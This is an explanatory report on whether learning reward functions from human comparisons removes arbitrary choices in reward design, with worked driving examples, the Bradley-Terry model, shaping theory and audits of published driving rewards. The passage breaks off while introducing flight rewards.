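# Does learning rewards from human feedback remove arbitrary choices or move them?

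## Reward functions, hand-tuned weights and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a controller (the software that steers a car, an aircraft or a robot) by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it to raise the scores. The scores come from a reward function, a formula or model that assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Usually a designer writes this function by hand, listing what should count and giving each item a weight. The designer then trains a controller and changes the weights if its behaviour looks wrong. Engineers call the result a hand-tuned reward. The main alternative is a preference-learned reward. People watch pairs of recorded behaviours and say which is better, and a program fits the reward function to their answers.

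Often the best defence of hand-tuned weights is that the result looked acceptable. Supporters of learning rewards from comparisons say it solves this problem. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it "circumvents reward engineering challenges". Critics answer that a designer who no longer picks weights still picks the people, the questions, the clips and the kind of model to fit, and may have no better reasons for those choices. To judge between these views, readers need to know how each method turns opinions about driving into numbers.

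### One overtaking decision, scored

Take a car on a motorway that has caught up with a slower truck. It can pull out and pass, or settle in behind. The rule by which the controller picks an action in each situation is the policy. A recorded stretch of behaviour, here twenty seconds of driving, is a trajectory, and the total reward over a trajectory is its return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return as

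$$G(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the car and the traffic at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, an average over many drives, since the traffic differs each time.

The usual hand-tuned reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities such as speed. Suppose the designer of this car settles on three and reads them once a second:

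- progress, in metres travelled during that second;
- gap, which counts 1 if the car is less than two seconds' travel behind the vehicle ahead and 0 otherwise;
- jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

The designer gives each metre of progress a weight of 0.02, each second spent too close a weight of −0.2, and each unit of jerk a weight of −0.05. These numbers are invented, but real controllers use the same arithmetic. Overtaking covers 600 metres, with four seconds too close to the truck before the car pulls out and a total jerk of 12. Its return is 0.02 × 600 − 0.2 × 4 − 0.05 × 12 = 10.6. Staying behind covers 500 metres with no time too close and a total jerk of 4, which gives a lower return of 9.8.

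Now change the gap weight from −0.2 to −0.5 and leave everything else alone.

| Trajectory | Progress (m) | Seconds too close | Total jerk | Return, gap weight −0.2 | Return, gap weight −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 600 | 4 | 12 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Stay behind | 500 | 0 | 4 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The ranking flips at a gap weight of −0.4, so a designer who picks arbitrarily between −0.3 and −0.5 is in effect deciding arbitrarily whether the car passes trucks.

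Because the weights in the sum stay constant, one can add up each feature over the trajectory before applying them. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write this as $R(\xi)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals for trajectory $\xi$ and $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights. Two trajectories with the same totals therefore get the same return. For example, whether the car signalled before pulling out is not among the three features, so it does not affect the return. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Multiplying all three weights by ten changes the returns to 106 and 98, with overtaking still ahead.

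Published reward functions have the same form but more terms. The reward in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) adds six weighted terms, for traffic signals, time to collision, efficiency, acceleration, jerk and speed, and a seventh weighted term replaces the whole sum when the car crashes. Designers also have to choose the form of each feature. According to *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), several preference studies use a driving simulator whose speed feature is $-(v-1)^2$, which peaks at a target speed of 1 and penalizes driving below that speed as much as driving above it by the same amount. Knox and colleagues list what a full account of driving would have to cover, including legality, fuel, vehicle wear, passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians and the climate,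 and note that all of it must be combined into one number.

Tuning reward weights by hand takes many attempts. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simple landing simulation, until the weights matched an expert's preferences. Participants changed the weights 50 times on average. Those who also saw a running score of their agreement with the expert still averaged 44 changes.

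How much the weights matter depends on what one measures. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues let a learning procedure set only two weights, for overtaking and for collisions, both 0.5 by default. One set of comparisons favoured aggressive driving and produced an overtaking weight of 2.7 and a collision penalty near zero. The other favoured timid driving and produced an overtaking weight of zero and a collision penalty of 2.4. The aggressive cars attempted far more overtaking, hit other cars more often and finished higher. The researchers labelled these comparisons using behavioural measures such as collisions, not a panel of raters. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), varying the weights on progress, comfort and distance barely changed performance on a driving benchmark, but deleting whole terms lowered it, progress most of all. These results are compatible because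 a benchmark score can stay flat while driving style changes. That planner's weights may also be far from any values at which rankings flip.

### From answers to weights

Learning from comparisons leaves the reward function in place and changes where its numbers come from. The procedure is a loop.

1. The current policy drives, typically in simulation, and the engineers store the trajectories. At the very start the policy may be random.
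2. A program draws two clips from the comparison set, the collection of trajectories available for this purpose. The two clips and the wording of the question make up one query.
3. A rater, a person whose judgements will shape the reward, watches both clips and picks the better one.
4. A fitting program adjusts the reward function until it predicts the raters' answers as well as it can.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize the fitted reward. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

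*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known form of this loop. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer a query. They could also declare a tie, which counted half for each clip, or decline to compare the pair, which the researchers then dropped.

Fitting the reward requires a preference model, an assumed link between the reward a rater has in mind and the answers the rater gives. The usual one, though not the only one, is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. For trajectories $A$ and $B$ with returns $G(A)$ and $G(B)$,

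$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)}+e^{G(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers one option depends only on how much its return exceeds the other's. It is one half when the returns are equal and rises towards 1 as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. With the first set of weights, the return for overtaking is higher by 10.6 − 9.8 = 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, about 0.69. With the gap weight at −0.5, the return for overtaking is lower by 0.4 and the probability drops to 0.40.

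Run the formula backwards and it becomes a way to learn weights. Suppose ten raters see the two clips, and four prefer overtaking while six prefer staying behind. If the gap weight were −0.2, the probability of those ten answers would be $0.69^4 \times 0.31^6$. If it were −0.5, the probability would be $0.40^4 \times 0.60^6$, about six times as large. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting rule, means choosing the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With the other two weights held fixed, −0.5 happens to be almost exactly the best value here. (Programmers usually describe the same calculation as minimizing a cross-entropy loss.)

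The other two weights are not fixed in practice, and one pair of clips cannot determine all three. Overtaking differs from staying behind by 100 metres of progress, four seconds spent too close and eight units of jerk. The ten answers therefore determine only the sum $100w_{\text{progress}}+4w_{\text{gap}}+8w_{\text{jerk}}$, at about −0.4. A gap weight of −0.2 fits just as well if the jerk weight is also −0.2. Distinguishing between these combinations requires other pairs, such as a jerky clip and a smooth one with the same gap. In the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and a series of well-chosen queries narrows the possible weights to a small region.

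The fit also gives meaning to the overall size of the weights, which had no effect on the ranking. If all the weights are multiplied by ten, the lead of 0.8 becomes 8, and the model predicts that a rater will choose overtaking with probability 0.9997. Larger weights therefore represent raters who more consistently choose the clip with the higher reward. But a constant added to every moment's reward cancels out when clips of equal length are compared, so no amount of such data can reveal it.

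The weighted sum is one model class, a family of reward functions from which the fitting program may choose. Decision trees and neural networks are others. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, so they did not need to write features by hand. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, they wanted a car that kept level with the other cars instead of passing them, which the game's score does not reward. After the researchers had answered about 1,300 queries themselves, the car stayed almost exactly even with moving traffic for a substantial part of each run, though changes of background disrupted this behaviour.

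The loop had to be repeated throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the fitted reward captured only part of the task, because the improving policy soon reached situations that no rater had judged. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

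Raters judge behaviour that someone or something else produced. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from demonstrations, such as a person driving, and infers the reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Some of the evidence on how drivers differ comes from demonstrations, so it concerns how people drive rather than how they judge driving.

Palan and colleagues assume that a person produces trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\Phi(\xi)}$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person achieves what they want. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with many more alternatives. If a driver passes the truck, the inferred weights should favour passing over staying behind and over everything else the car could have done in those twenty seconds. One demonstration therefore gives more information than one comparison, but it requires a stronger assumption,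 that the driver was both trying and able to do what they like best.

That assumption fails in ordinary situations. Most people cannot steer a many-jointed robot arm well enough to show what they want from it. People may also want a machine to behave differently from how they do. Palan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did not want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves did. A program that watched someone tailgate would infer a small penalty for close gaps, but the same person, judging clips as a passenger, might keep choosing the one with the longer gap. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations generally do not identify a reward robustly, and that it is hard for a controller trained on them to outperform the demonstrator.

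Each comparison yields only a single yes or no. Palan and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to find the rough region of the weights and comparisons to refine it. Fifteen people each spent about thirty minutes training a physical robot arm this way, and rated it as better at learning what they wanted than an arm trained by inverse reinforcement learning alone.

### A short history

Two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The early systems were small. Akrour's group asked for preferences between whole trajectories and assumed that the reward was a linear function of hand-coded features.

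Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied learning from comparisons to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They argued that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give one a numerical score, and easier to say which of two they prefer. Their program generated its own queries, looking for the pair of trajectories for which either answer would eliminate the most candidate weights. They tested it in a driving simulator and then with real people. They said they chose queries carefully because the learned reward depends strongly on which environments and trajectories the training includes. In the Stanford slides' summary of such learning in a simulator, the car drove erratically with no queries, followed its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

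Christiano and colleagues showed in the same year that the approach scaled to deep neural networks. In a set of simulated robot tasks, 700 queries were nearly enough to match training on the true reward. Researchers then applied the method to language models. The reading list in Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024* runs from an experiment on four text tasks in 2019, through summarization in 2020, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which applied the method to a general-purpose model. By then it was usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover corrections, ratings and spoken advice as well as comparisons. Developers still collect comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

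Some driving research still fits a separate reward model to human comparisons. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026), people compared side-by-side clips of simulated driving, and the researchers fitted a reward with the Bradley-Terry loss. But Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find that preference methods for driving now usually skip the separate reward model. The leading technique, direct preference optimization, adjusts the policy itself to make the preferred trajectory more likely and the rejected one less likely.

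The preferences don't always come from raters. Among the systems Yang and colleagues survey, one takes its pairs from moments when an expert driver took over, another uses a vision-language model to choose the preferred option, and a third, DriveDPO, combines similarity to human driving with rule-based safety scores. Designers wrote DriveDPO's rules, so its preferences come partly from a hand-made formula.

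## What makes a choice of reward arbitrary

In this report, a choice is arbitrary if the available reasons do not favour it over some alternative and switching to that alternative would change behaviour. The gap weight in the overtaking example is arbitrary because the designer had no reason to prefer −0.3 or −0.5, and switching between them changes whether the car passes the truck.

Machine learning research has a formal counterpart. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, review 80 papers on what happens when several models pass every test a developer has set and still behave differently. They call this multiplicity, and two models $h_1$ and $h_2$ exhibit it if

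$$\delta_i^P(h_1,h_2)\le\epsilon_i^P\ \text{ for every performance measure } i,\quad\text{and}\quad \delta^M(h_1,h_2)>\epsilon^M.$$

Each $\delta$ is the difference between the two models on some measure, and each $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the developer is willing to ignore. The first inequality means the developer has no reason to prefer either model, and the second means the models behave differently. So whether a choice is arbitrary depends partly on which tests the developer runs. Two gap weights may tie on a driving benchmark, but one may turn out better once the developer also measures how often passengers feel sick.

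### Hard cases

A choice of weight can be arbitrary relative to some alternatives but not others. Rear-end collisions are a good reason to reject a gap weight of zero, and the need to merge into busy traffic is a good reason to reject −50. But the evidence still leaves a range of values with no reason to prefer one over another. If that range runs from −0.3 to −0.5, it includes −0.4, where the ranking of the two trajectories flips, so the decision about the truck depends on an arbitrary choice. If better evidence narrowed the range to between −0.45 and −0.5, the exact number would still be arbitrary, but the decision would no longer depend on it.

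The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguished choosing an option for a reason from picking one without a reason to prefer it. Her example of picking is taking one candy from a bowl of candies that all look the same. Setting reward weights is seldom like this. Suppose a designer cannot decide between a setting that gets passengers home sooner and one that leaves cyclists more room. If the two were exactly tied, making the first setting one second faster would be enough reason to choose it. Usually it would not be enough, which suggests that the designer has no agreed rate for trading passengers' time against cyclists' room. The definition counts this choice as arbitrary too, and measuring journey times more precisely will not help the designer make it.

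Conventions are harder to classify. There may never have been much reason to drive on the right instead of the left, but developers of a car for France now have a decisive reason to choose the right, since everyone else there drives on that side. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish intentional choices, which developers make knowing their effects, from conventional choices, which they copy out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random draws). They add that most real choices mix all three. By the definition used here, a copied weight is arbitrary unless the copying itself does some good. An engineer who takes a jerk weight from a well-known paper can compare results with that paper, which gives a researcher a reason to use the weight but doesn't give a passenger any reason to prefer it.

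The word "available" also needs clarifying. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, examine complaints about arbitrary algorithms in hiring and lending, and conclude that a decision must fit the evidence, not necessarily the facts. On their view, a lender who adopts a scoring tool that good evidence supports has acted reasonably, even if the tool later performs poorly. That seems right for rewards as well, but a designer who never looks for evidence will have few reasons available. The word should therefore also cover evidence that the designer could have obtained with reasonable effort, for instance by running both weights in a simulator overnight.

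### Taste, noise and mistakes

A subjective choice is not necessarily arbitrary. A driver's preference for long gaps is a reason, and perhaps the best one, to give gaps a large weight in the reward for the driver's own car, even if the driver can't defend the preference to anyone else. But it doesn't justify the weight in a stranger's car, and a preference for passing cyclists closely is not a reason that a cyclist has to accept.

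Random error is also different from arbitrary choice. The ten raters in the earlier example split six to four against overtaking, which put the fitted gap weight at about −0.5. Another ten people from the same population might split six to four in favour, which would put it at about −0.3. Asking a thousand raters would remove most of this variation. But if the designer asked only car owners, and cyclists see things differently, asking more car owners would not correct for that. Ganesh and colleagues similarly distinguish variance, which is how much one model's predictions move when the data change, from multiplicity, which is disagreement among acceptable models produced by different decisions anywhere in the development process. The random seed involves both. Chance produces the differences between runs, but if two runs yield equally good cars that overtake differently, keeping one of them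 is an arbitrary choice.

Finally, a designer may make a mistake, such as flipping a sign so that the reward encourages collisions. It is better to reserve "arbitrary" for cases in which the reasons favour neither option, although the first half of the definition, read literally, also covers mistakes, since no reason favours them. Endicott (2014), in *Arbitrariness*, argues for a similar distinction in law. India's Supreme Court held that the government had acted arbitrarily by handing out mobile-phone spectrum first come, first served, reasoning that an auction would have served the public better. Endicott objects that a decision is not arbitrary merely because another would have been better. Corruption would have been a sounder ground for the ruling, because a bribe is no reason for a public decision.

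Creel and Hellman use the word more broadly. They call a selection tool arbitrary if it achieves its user's ends less well than it could, so a clumsy hand-tuned reward would count. Endicott's narrower usage suits the present question better, because under the broad one any method that produced a better controller would be less arbitrary by definition, leaving nothing to investigate.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

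Some changes to a reward fail the second condition because the best policy stays the same. The simplest is multiplying every reward by ten, which doesn't change the ranking, as in the overtaking example. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the classic result on such changes.

The less obvious case is shaping, the practice of adding bonus rewards to help a controller learn faster. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show how this can go wrong. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for stepping from the last position to the goal. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move is now worth 2 and a backward move −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can collect more reward by repeating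 this forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real instance from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding program for heading towards its goal but did not punish it for heading away, and the program rode in circles around the starting point.

The repair is to give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and to make the bonus the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

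Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number no larger than 1 by which training shrinks rewards that arrive later. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row still add 3 for a forward move, but they subtract 3 for a backward one. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did before any shaping. In general, the bonuses cancel along the way. With $\gamma=1$,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

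If every run from a given start finishes in the same end state, all returns shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. With discounting, the end state's contribution instead shrinks toward zero as runs get longer. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

These guarantees cover the best policy, but real training stops short of it. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is. Shaping can therefore lead to a different controller if training ends early. Scale can also matter when an algorithm rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, as many do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy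 Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that potential-based shaping leaves such policies unchanged but rescaling can change them. In a single choice, such a policy can follow the same formula as a Bradley-Terry rater. Multiplying the rewards by ten would then take it from overtaking about seven times in ten to overtaking almost every time, unless the designer also multiplies the bonus for randomness by ten.

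According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct bonuses, which lack potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Hand-tuning mostly consists of changing one weight relative to the others, which in general is neither a rescaling of the reward nor a difference in potentials.

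### What comparisons leave undetermined

Learning a reward from raters can also leave the choice arbitrary, because several reward functions often fit the answers equally well, however many answers there are. The reward is then only partially identifiable. According to Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity does no harm if any two rewards that would produce the same data also produce the same policy. Rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping usually meet this condition, but some others do not.

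*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which each step towards a goal has a reward of −1. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy then avoids the goal to keep collecting reward. But when raters compare clips of equal length, the added constant cancels, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers for both rewards. Knox and colleagues call the choice between such rewards arbitrary, and it meets both parts of the definition. Engineers commonly avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. Changing the questions can also solve it. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited answers about clips of any length determine the reward for every transition that can occur, provided that raters follow the model with a known amount of noise.

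That proof depends largely on noise in the raters' answers. Knox and colleagues imagine a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that yields either $r_{\text{win}}$ or −10 with equal probability. At $r_{\text{win}}=11$ the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the best policy takes it; at $r_{\text{win}}=9$ it is worth −0.5 and the best policy declines. Raters who never err will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their answers cannot distinguish the two. Raters who err as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would choose safety over winning about once in 60,000 answers if winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Enough answers would in principle reveal the difference, but nobody collects that many for one query, and the result would depend on people's rarest errors following the formula exactly.

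*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons identify differences in reward only across the range of behaviour they cover. Beyond that range, the fitted values depend on how the program happens to extrapolate. Demonstrations can be ambiguous even about situations that appear in the data. Suppose that hard braking on a wet road ends in a slide half the time. A reward of 0 for stopping cleanly and −10 for sliding averages −5, and so does the perverse reward with those numbers swapped. Both rewards recommend braking equally often, so watching a good driver on wet roads cannot show which is right. On ice, where nine in ten attempts end in a slide, the first averages −9 and the second −1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that may depend on an action's outcome. Comparisons can help distinguish such rewards, because a rater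 can see a clip with a slide next to one without.

All of this takes the preference model as given, and *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops that assumption. It writes the log-odds of preferring option $A$ to option $B$ as

$$\ell_{AB}=\beta_{AB}\,(v_A-v_B)+\eta_{AB},$$

where $v$ is reward, $\beta$ is how much attention the rater pays to it, and $\eta$ is a default, a lean towards one answer whatever the rewards. For any rewards at all, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. When four raters in ten prefer overtaking, the log-odds are about −0.4. With full attention ($\beta=1$) and no default, overtaking is worse by 0.4. But it could equally be better by 0.8, with raters leaning towards the calmer-looking clip by 1.2. More answers of the same kind, or a larger neural network, would not decide between these readings. The Bradley-Terry model decides by leaving defaults out.

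Other kinds of question can supply some of the missing information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which the noise varies from item to item, so scaling up the reward and noise together doesn't change the model's predictions. Asking whether each item, judged on its own, meets each of two fixed thresholds is enough to recover the reward and the noise.

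### Choosing by a fair procedure

Suppose the designer can't decide between weights of −0.3 and −0.5 and tosses a coin. Creel and Hellman point out that someone can have a reason to use a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest way to share out loans or jobs. That reason supports tossing the coin, but not one weight over the other, so the resulting weight is still arbitrary even though the decision to toss was not. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone likewise distinguishes picking from drawing lots, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

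Flipping a coin is also a poor substitute for looking for reasons that could be found. Ganesh and colleagues repeat the analogy of a judge who decides cases by coin flip. The flip is impartial, but the parties came for a decision on the merits. A designer who chooses a gap weight by coin flip is in much the same position as the judge if a week of simulation would have shown which weight causes more collisions.

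Voting is different, because the outcome depends on what people want. If those who share the road vote for −0.5, their preference is a reason to use it. Endicott makes the related point that judges' discretion is not arbitrary when there is good reason for them to have it. Raters' answers could justify a reward in the same way, provided there is a good reason to consult those raters. But a vote cannot justify the choice of who votes or what they are asked.

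### Three questions for any choice

A choice of reward needs defending only if it changes behaviour. The invariance theorems show whether it does for a few kinds of change. For the rest, the designer can train a controller with each option and compare how the controllers drive.

One test of whether a choice of reward is arbitrary is whether the designer could justify it to the people affected. Having a reason is not always enough. A manufacturer that finds pushy cars sell better has a reason to set a low penalty for following too closely, so by Creel and Hellman's standard it does not act arbitrarily, but a truck driver being tailgated is unlikely to be persuaded. Creel and Hellman also argue that an isolated arbitrary decision by a lender or employer generally wrongs nobody. They worry about scale, because when one algorithm replaces thousands of separate decision-makers, the same people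 lose out everywhere. Their argument is about loans and jobs and only partly applies to roads. Still, a cyclist can put one inconsiderate driver down to bad luck, which is harder in a city where every car uses the same reward.

Whether a choice of reward is arbitrary depends partly on whether people can see that somebody made it. A colleague or an inspector can find a gap weight of −0.5 in a file and ask about it, but the decision to draw clips only from daytime driving may leave no trace in the fitted reward. According to *Witnessing Arbitrariness*, the duty to give reasons in public law restrains arbitrary power partly because it lets the public hold officials to account. Creel and Hellman add that explanations help to expose forbidden grounds for decisions and let people correct false information about themselves. A passenger who learns that the car follows closely because ten raters preferred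 it can at least ask who those raters were.

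## Arbitrary choices in hand-tuned driving and flight rewards

Researchers who train driving controllers usually publish at least part of the reward, so others can check it. Knox and colleagues checked the rewards in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020, including every paper on the subject that they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the time step length and the conditions that end a drive, so they wrote to the designers for the missing details.

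All eight design teams that explained how they chose the numbers in their rewards had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that trial and error is common well beyond driving. Of the 24 expert practitioners it surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward that way. Learning rewards from human feedback is supposed to replace this practice.

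### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone agrees that staying parked is better. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

One of the seven comes from the 2017 paper by Dosovitskiy and colleagues that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The reward adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 for driving fully on the pavement or in the wrong lane. Collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a weight of −0.00002. A car that covers 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, ends up fully in the wrong lane and is destroyed in a crash therefore gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car gets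 0. Total destruction lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The collision weight would have to be about 25 million times larger for the parked car to score higher.

Other designers chose bigger penalties, but the rest of the reward outweighed or matched them. CIRL, a 2018 system by Liang and colleagues, adds the car's speed in km/h to the return ten times a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty. A 2020 reward by Wang and colleagues subtracts 50 for a crash and the same amount for running out of time.

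One of the seven rewards, however, was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A crash also usually ends the drive, so the car loses any reward from the rest of the route. Under the CARLA reward, arriving safely is worth 1,003, about twice as much as crashing halfway, so a controller that can complete the route still has an incentive to avoid crashes. The fault matters when driving is risky and the alternative is to wait, as in a snowstorm.

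Ranking crashing above staying parked is a mistake, not an arbitrary choice as defined in the previous section, because there is a good reason to rank them the other way. It is harder to decide what number to use instead.

### How many crashes are acceptable

A second test of Knox and colleagues turns a reward into a crash rate. Suppose a car that sets out arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. Its expected return is $p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$. At the indifference point, this equals the return for staying parked:

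$$G_{\text{park}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{G_{\text{park}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}}-G_{\text{crash}}}.$$

If parking is worth 0, arriving 100 and crashing −950, then $p=950/1050$, about 0.905. Under this reward, setting out is better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in ten. If each trip is a kilometre long, the car breaks even at 9.5 safe trips per crash. Adding the half kilometre driven before the crash gives one crash every 10 km.

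Two published rewards passed the first test and so have an indifference point. Isele and colleagues designed one in 2018 for crossing intersections with a limited view. The other is from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Crash rate at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: even a certain crash beats parking |
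| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None: even a certain crash beats parking |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 trip in 6 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1 trip in 26 |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives −2,342, and their published $p$ of 0.9617 matches that figure.)

The LeTS-Drive trips are about 40 metres long, so its rate comes to about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with rough estimates for human drivers. Even this reward, the most cautious of the nine, would favour letting a controller drive if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the human figures count crashes reported to the police and the LeTS-Drive car moves at about walking pace. But counting minor bumps is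 unlikely to close a gap that large.

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. If the penalty is too large, a controller that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a controller that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

The comparison with human drivers gives only a range for the crash return. American society forbids drunk driving and allows 16-year-olds to drive sober, so the highest crash rate it accepts presumably lies between those of drunk and sober teenagers, which differ by a factor of 37 in Knox and colleagues' estimate. In the example with one-kilometre trips and 100 for arriving, matching the drunk teenager's crash rate requires a crash return of about −200,000, and matching the sober teenager's requires about −7.4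 million, which rules out −950. Unless the designer finds better evidence, any choice within the range that affects when the car sets out is arbitrary.

### Hints about how to drive

Unlike collisions, many features in driving rewards don't matter in themselves. Designers include them to encourage good driving. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contained shaping of this kind. Designers rewarded cars for passing other vehicles, and penalized them for changing lanes, straying from the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel or having the turn signal on.

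Each hint can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Jaritz and colleagues, who designed the racing game's reward, reported that their cars missed the best line through the track partly because the reward kept them near the centre. Potential-based shaping would have kept the hints from changing which policy is best, but none of the eight closely studied papers with shaping separated the hints from the goal or discussed any such guarantee.

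The weight on a hint is especially hard to justify. A designer can defend a collision penalty by pointing to the harm that collisions do, but being 30 centimetres from the centre of a lane does no comparable harm. In a 2019 highway reward by Min and colleagues, each overtaken vehicle adds 0.5, each lane change subtracts 0.25 and a collision subtracts 10. Twenty overtakes offset a collision, or forty if each needs a lane change, and nobody would propose either ratio as a view about road safety.

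Later reviews suggest the practice has continued. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that designers of driving systems still pay too little attention to the reward, and notes that good driving depends on region, weather and road type. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for reaching waypoints, aligning the car's heading and finishing quickly. It also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which even a parked car would collect.

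According to Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most research reports results on established benchmarks that come with a reward. Many researchers therefore never choose a reward themselves, and inherit the choices of the team that built the benchmark. Roy adds that choosing a reward becomes a pressing problem when someone builds a real application.

### Three rewards for a fast jet

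Rewards for aircraft raise the same difficulties. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, wrote three for a simulated fast jet, to stand in for human judges while they tested a method of learning rewards. In the chase task, the jet pursues another that flies erratically for 20 time steps of about a second each. The reward at each step is

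$$R_{\text{chase}}=-\big(|d-20|+10\,e+5\,r+100\,[h<50]\big).$$

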